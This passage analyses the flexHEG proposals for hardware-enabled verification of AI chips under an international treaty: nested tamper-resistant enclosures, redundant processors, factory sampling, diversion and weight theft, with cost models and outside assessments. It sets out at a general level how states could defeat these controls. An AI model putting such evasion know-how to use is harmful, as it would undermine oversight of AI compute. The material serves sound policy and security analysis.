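Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a chip-sized enclosure inside a larger one. Altering the chip's circuits would probably require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire microscopic parts. The outer enclosure would make it harder to get such tools into place. Combining the two enclosures is much less useful if both rely on the same kind of sensor, or if one state helped to design both.

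Redundant processors protect against a dishonest manufacturer. A device could contain three guarantee processors from different makers, running the same instructions and voting on the result, so that two uncompromised processors would outvote one with a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, in which each bloc supplies one processor and the device locks if the outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could trust it too, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. But either bloc could sabotage the device by making its processor produce a different output.

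Redundancy does not help with mistakes that the processors share. If they all run the same firmware, they all have the same bugs and enforce the same badly written rules. They may also share an enclosure, and an attacker who opens it could tamper with the circuit that compares their outputs. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this circuit needs an enclosure both sides trust. They suggest nesting enclosures made by different blocs, or having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give each bloc a strong reason to build them well.

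### Layers outside the device

Inspections and cameras can work even if the enclosure is breakable. Aarne and Petrie would add power logs, so that an owner who switched off a chip to tamper with it would have to explain the gap. Failed devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, because a state could otherwise open chips and report them as broken.

Intelligence agencies would look for cheating that inspectors had missed. They could search satellite images for secret data centres, infiltrate rival agencies, or notice when AI researchers suddenly changed their behaviour. Aarne and Petrie's precedents include Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. The operation shows that intelligence agencies can find a hidden facility without inspectors, but it is a less reassuring model for a treaty because Israel bombed the site without first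 reporting it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

In Part I, Petrie and colleagues also suggest rewarding whistleblowers and using financial intelligence. Whistleblowers would probably help less against a government that punishes leaks severely than against a company.

A covert adversary has to get past all these outer layers, because it wants to look compliant. An overt adversary can remove most of them at once by expelling the inspectors, disconnecting the cameras and keeping its broken chips. Foreign intelligence agencies would still be watching, but they could not stop the chips from working. Defence against an overt state therefore depends mostly on the protections inside the device.

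### From "unclear" to "likely"

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear" whether states could defeat the best secure enclosures, but in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures". Both reports leave the marginal cost per device unknown.

Petrie and Aarne cite no new attack to explain the change, and elsewhere in Part II they still call the certified devices' resistance to states unclear. The new wording therefore seems to reflect a more pessimistic judgement rather than a new finding. It still matters, because it comes from people who want the technology built and concerns the layer of defence that a state acting openly can't remove just by sending people home.

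Better enclosures may be possible. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects with more advanced defences. But in their roadmap for an effort costing $10 million to $100 million, they give tamper resistance a lower priority than tamper evidence, partly because they expect companies to develop tamper resistance to protect their models.

The flexHEG reports suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be the better judges of enclosures meant to stop overt tampering by states. This creates a problem for a treaty, because a government that knows how to open an enclosure has a reason to tell its rivals that the enclosure is secure. Its classified assessment could guide its own decisions but would do little to reassure anyone else.

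Petrie and colleagues acknowledge in Part I that a very high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve. They hope that early deployments, driven by export controls and companies' own security needs, will expose flaws and build the trust that Dalrymple's original vision assumed. These deployments would probably reveal ordinary faults, but they would be a poor test of resistance to states, because a state with a working attack might save it for a more important use.

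Aarne and Petrie say a registry of chips would be unnecessary only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and always able to block violations, and nobody was worried about chips outside the system. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on flexHEGs.

### Attacks before the device reaches its owner

The reports offer protections against four kinds of attack without guaranteeing prevention. Some of these protections deter a state through the risk of exposure, while others only increase the resources it needs to succeed.

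| Attack | Main protections | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An overt state opens the enclosure | Sensors that trigger the disabling of the chip | Made costlier |
| A state plants a weakness while helping to design or build the device | Joint review of the design, oversight of factories, random testing | Made costlier at the design stage, deterred during production |
| A state diverts AI chips before they are sealed | Supply-chain tracking, or AI chips that work only with their own guarantee processor | Deterred, or prevented if the pairing is secure |
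| A state steals data from one device | Erasure of keys after a breach | Made costlier |

Planted weaknesses are especially worrying because a single one could affect every device. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think a similar weakness might be even harder to spot in an enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography.

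The flexHEG reports propose that experts from rival states design the enclosure together and justify every choice. This would make a strange choice hard to hide, but it would offer less protection against a sensible-looking choice that happens to suit an attack only one of the states knows about.

During production, the danger is that someone secretly alters some of the devices. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each bloc in the factories, send guarantee processors to randomly chosen testing sites, and assign finished devices to customers at random. They would also test about one finished device in a thousand in detail. If a state had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

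1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63 percent

As with inspections, small-scale tampering is much harder to catch. If only ten devices are altered, the chance of detection is about 1 percent. Random assignment helps because a state that had altered ten devices could not count on receiving them.

Aarne and Petrie argue that even an imperfect version of these measures would probably keep production from being the weakest link. That is plausible for secretly altered devices, but sampling cannot catch a weakness in the approved design, because every device that contains it will match the plans.

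Diversion is a simpler attack. If the guarantee processor is a separate part, a state could intercept AI chips before the processor is added and use them without restriction. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues call this a major potential downside of the separate design. They suggest cryptographically pairing each AI chip with one guarantee processor, so that the chip can't run without it, but they list secure pairing among the open research questions.

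Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would make diversion harder, because the factory would produce both together. But it would take years, like other changes to chip designs, and Petrie and Aarne warn that deep integration would make the processor harder for outsiders to audit.

### Whether a high price is enough

Whether a flexHEG can meet the easier standard, of costing most attackers more to break than they would gain, depends heavily on how often an attack succeeds. Suppose each chip is worth v, each attempt costs a, an attempt succeeds with probability s, and every failure destroys the chip. The average cost of freeing one chip is

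C = (a + (1 − s) × v) / s

For illustration, suppose a state wants 100,000 unrestricted chips. Each chip is worth $30,000 and each attempt costs $5,000.

| Success rate | Average cost per freed chip | Cost of freeing 100,000 chips | Chips the state would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | $13,750 | $1.4 billion | 125,000 |
| 20 percent | $145,000 | $14.5 billion | 500,000 |

The cost of developing the attack is extra. If it came to $1 billion, it would add $10,000 per chip if 100,000 chips were freed, but only $1,000 per chip if a million were. This is why the marginal cost matters so much for large-scale cheating.

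The argument works well at a 20 percent success rate, because a state that could buy or make unprotected chips for about $30,000 each would do that instead of tampering. If it could not get more chips, the losses might matter more than the money, since a state that started with 100,000 chips would be left with about 20,000.

At an 80 percent success rate, the argument is much weaker. The 100,000 chips would be worth $3 billion, and a government that badly wanted to use them freely might well pay another $1.4 billion. Its engineers would probably also improve with practice, and at a 95 percent success rate the bill would fall to about $680 million. Nobody has published figures for a real flexHEG, so there is no way to tell which case is closer to the truth.

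The benefit of cheating is just as uncertain. In Part I, Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple game-theoretic model of when states would keep to an agreement. It suggests that an agreement would be stable if three conditions held:

- Other states could detect a defection quickly enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the AI race to 75 percent or less.
- The participants saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without coordination.
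- They did not value winning at 1.5 times the existing balance of power or more.

If staying in the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, a defector at these limits can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is almost the same as staying. A government slightly more confident of winning, or less worried about catastrophe, would prefer to defect. If it believed that AI would decide the balance of power, even a cost of $14.5 billion might not deter it. Quick detection may therefore do more to keep an agreement stable than expensive enclosures would.

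### When one success is enough

A high cost per chip protects very little when the attacker needs only one chip. In the same example, one successful attack would cost an average of $145,000 at a 20 percent success rate and about $3.5 million at 1 percent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* puts each frontier developer's spending at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Once a state had developed an attack method, stealing a model's weights could be far cheaper than training a comparable model.

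The thief would still have to reach a device that held the weights and extract them before the device erased its keys. A large model may also be spread over many chips, so one device might hold only part of it.

However, the communication system that Petrie and Aarne propose could make a single breach more damaging. Each device would encrypt everything it sends with one key and share that key with all its approved recipients, which is efficient when many chips need the same data. An attacker who broke into one recipient could use the keys stored there to read everything those senders transmitted. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this and suggest occasional extra signatures, which would make forged messages harder to pass off but would not keep the data secret.

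They also suggest that devices regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that investigators can check any device that goes silent. This could stop the owner from putting a compromised chip back into service, but it would not recover a stolen model. Petrie and colleagues recognised in the interim report that a high cost per device is enough for some threats. For others, they thought it would be better to prevent even a single theft, but they did not show how to guarantee that.

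### Assessments from outside the project

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) grew out of a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Petrie co-wrote it, so it is only partly an outside view. It treats protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge, and concludes that regulators will probably need strong evidence that the mechanisms are robust and costly to bypass. The flexHEG reports do not yet provide that evidence, but their plans to have outside teams attack the designs are a reasonable way to start gathering it.

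The workshop paper favours mechanisms that can be added to existing chips, because new chip designs take years and unprotected chips accumulate meanwhile. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find added hardware easier to separate from the chip. The best answer they give is to put both inside an enclosure, so protection again depends on how strong the enclosure is.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a more independent assessment, reviews 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. It places flexHEG-based verification in the category "requires R&D", for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The rating is based on published work, not a security test, so it is evidence about the project's maturity.

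Ansari is fairly optimistic about resisting physical attacks. States have laboratories that can open chips, probe them and edit their circuits, but Ansari calls doing this to thousands of chips "economically implausible". This supports the flexHEG reports' argument about cost, although Ansari gives no cost per chip. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious, and allow that a state acting openly could develop a systematic process for disabling the protection on many chips.

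Ansari considers supply-chain attacks the more serious danger from states, because a backdoor added during design or manufacture could affect an entire production run. Redundant processors and random testing are the best defence, though neither would detect a flaw in an enclosure design that everyone has approved.

Another objection is that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure. The main alternative Ansari considers, the embedded off-switch, uses many small security blocks. These would provide redundancy, but each block would be exposed and might be too small to contain good defences against probing and voltage attacks. Ansari accepts that a flexHEG is easier to protect physically because it can concentrate its defences around one processor.

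Attackers may also benefit as time passes. Ansari warns that controls on AI hardware depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this may not last. As more states learn to make such chips, fewer will need to break into a flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne estimate that their system could be deployed within two to four years if it proves easy to add to existing hardware. If not, deployment would have to wait for new chip designs.

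Ansari concludes that the right standard for states is tamper evidence, on the model of IAEA inspections, rather than perfect tamper-proofing. This matches the order of work in Part II, but other means are needed to deal with a state that tampers openly. Aarne and Petrie assume that other states can deter detectable attacks by threatening to retaliate, but deterrence depends on how much the attacker fears retaliation, and the most powerful states may have the least reason to fear it.
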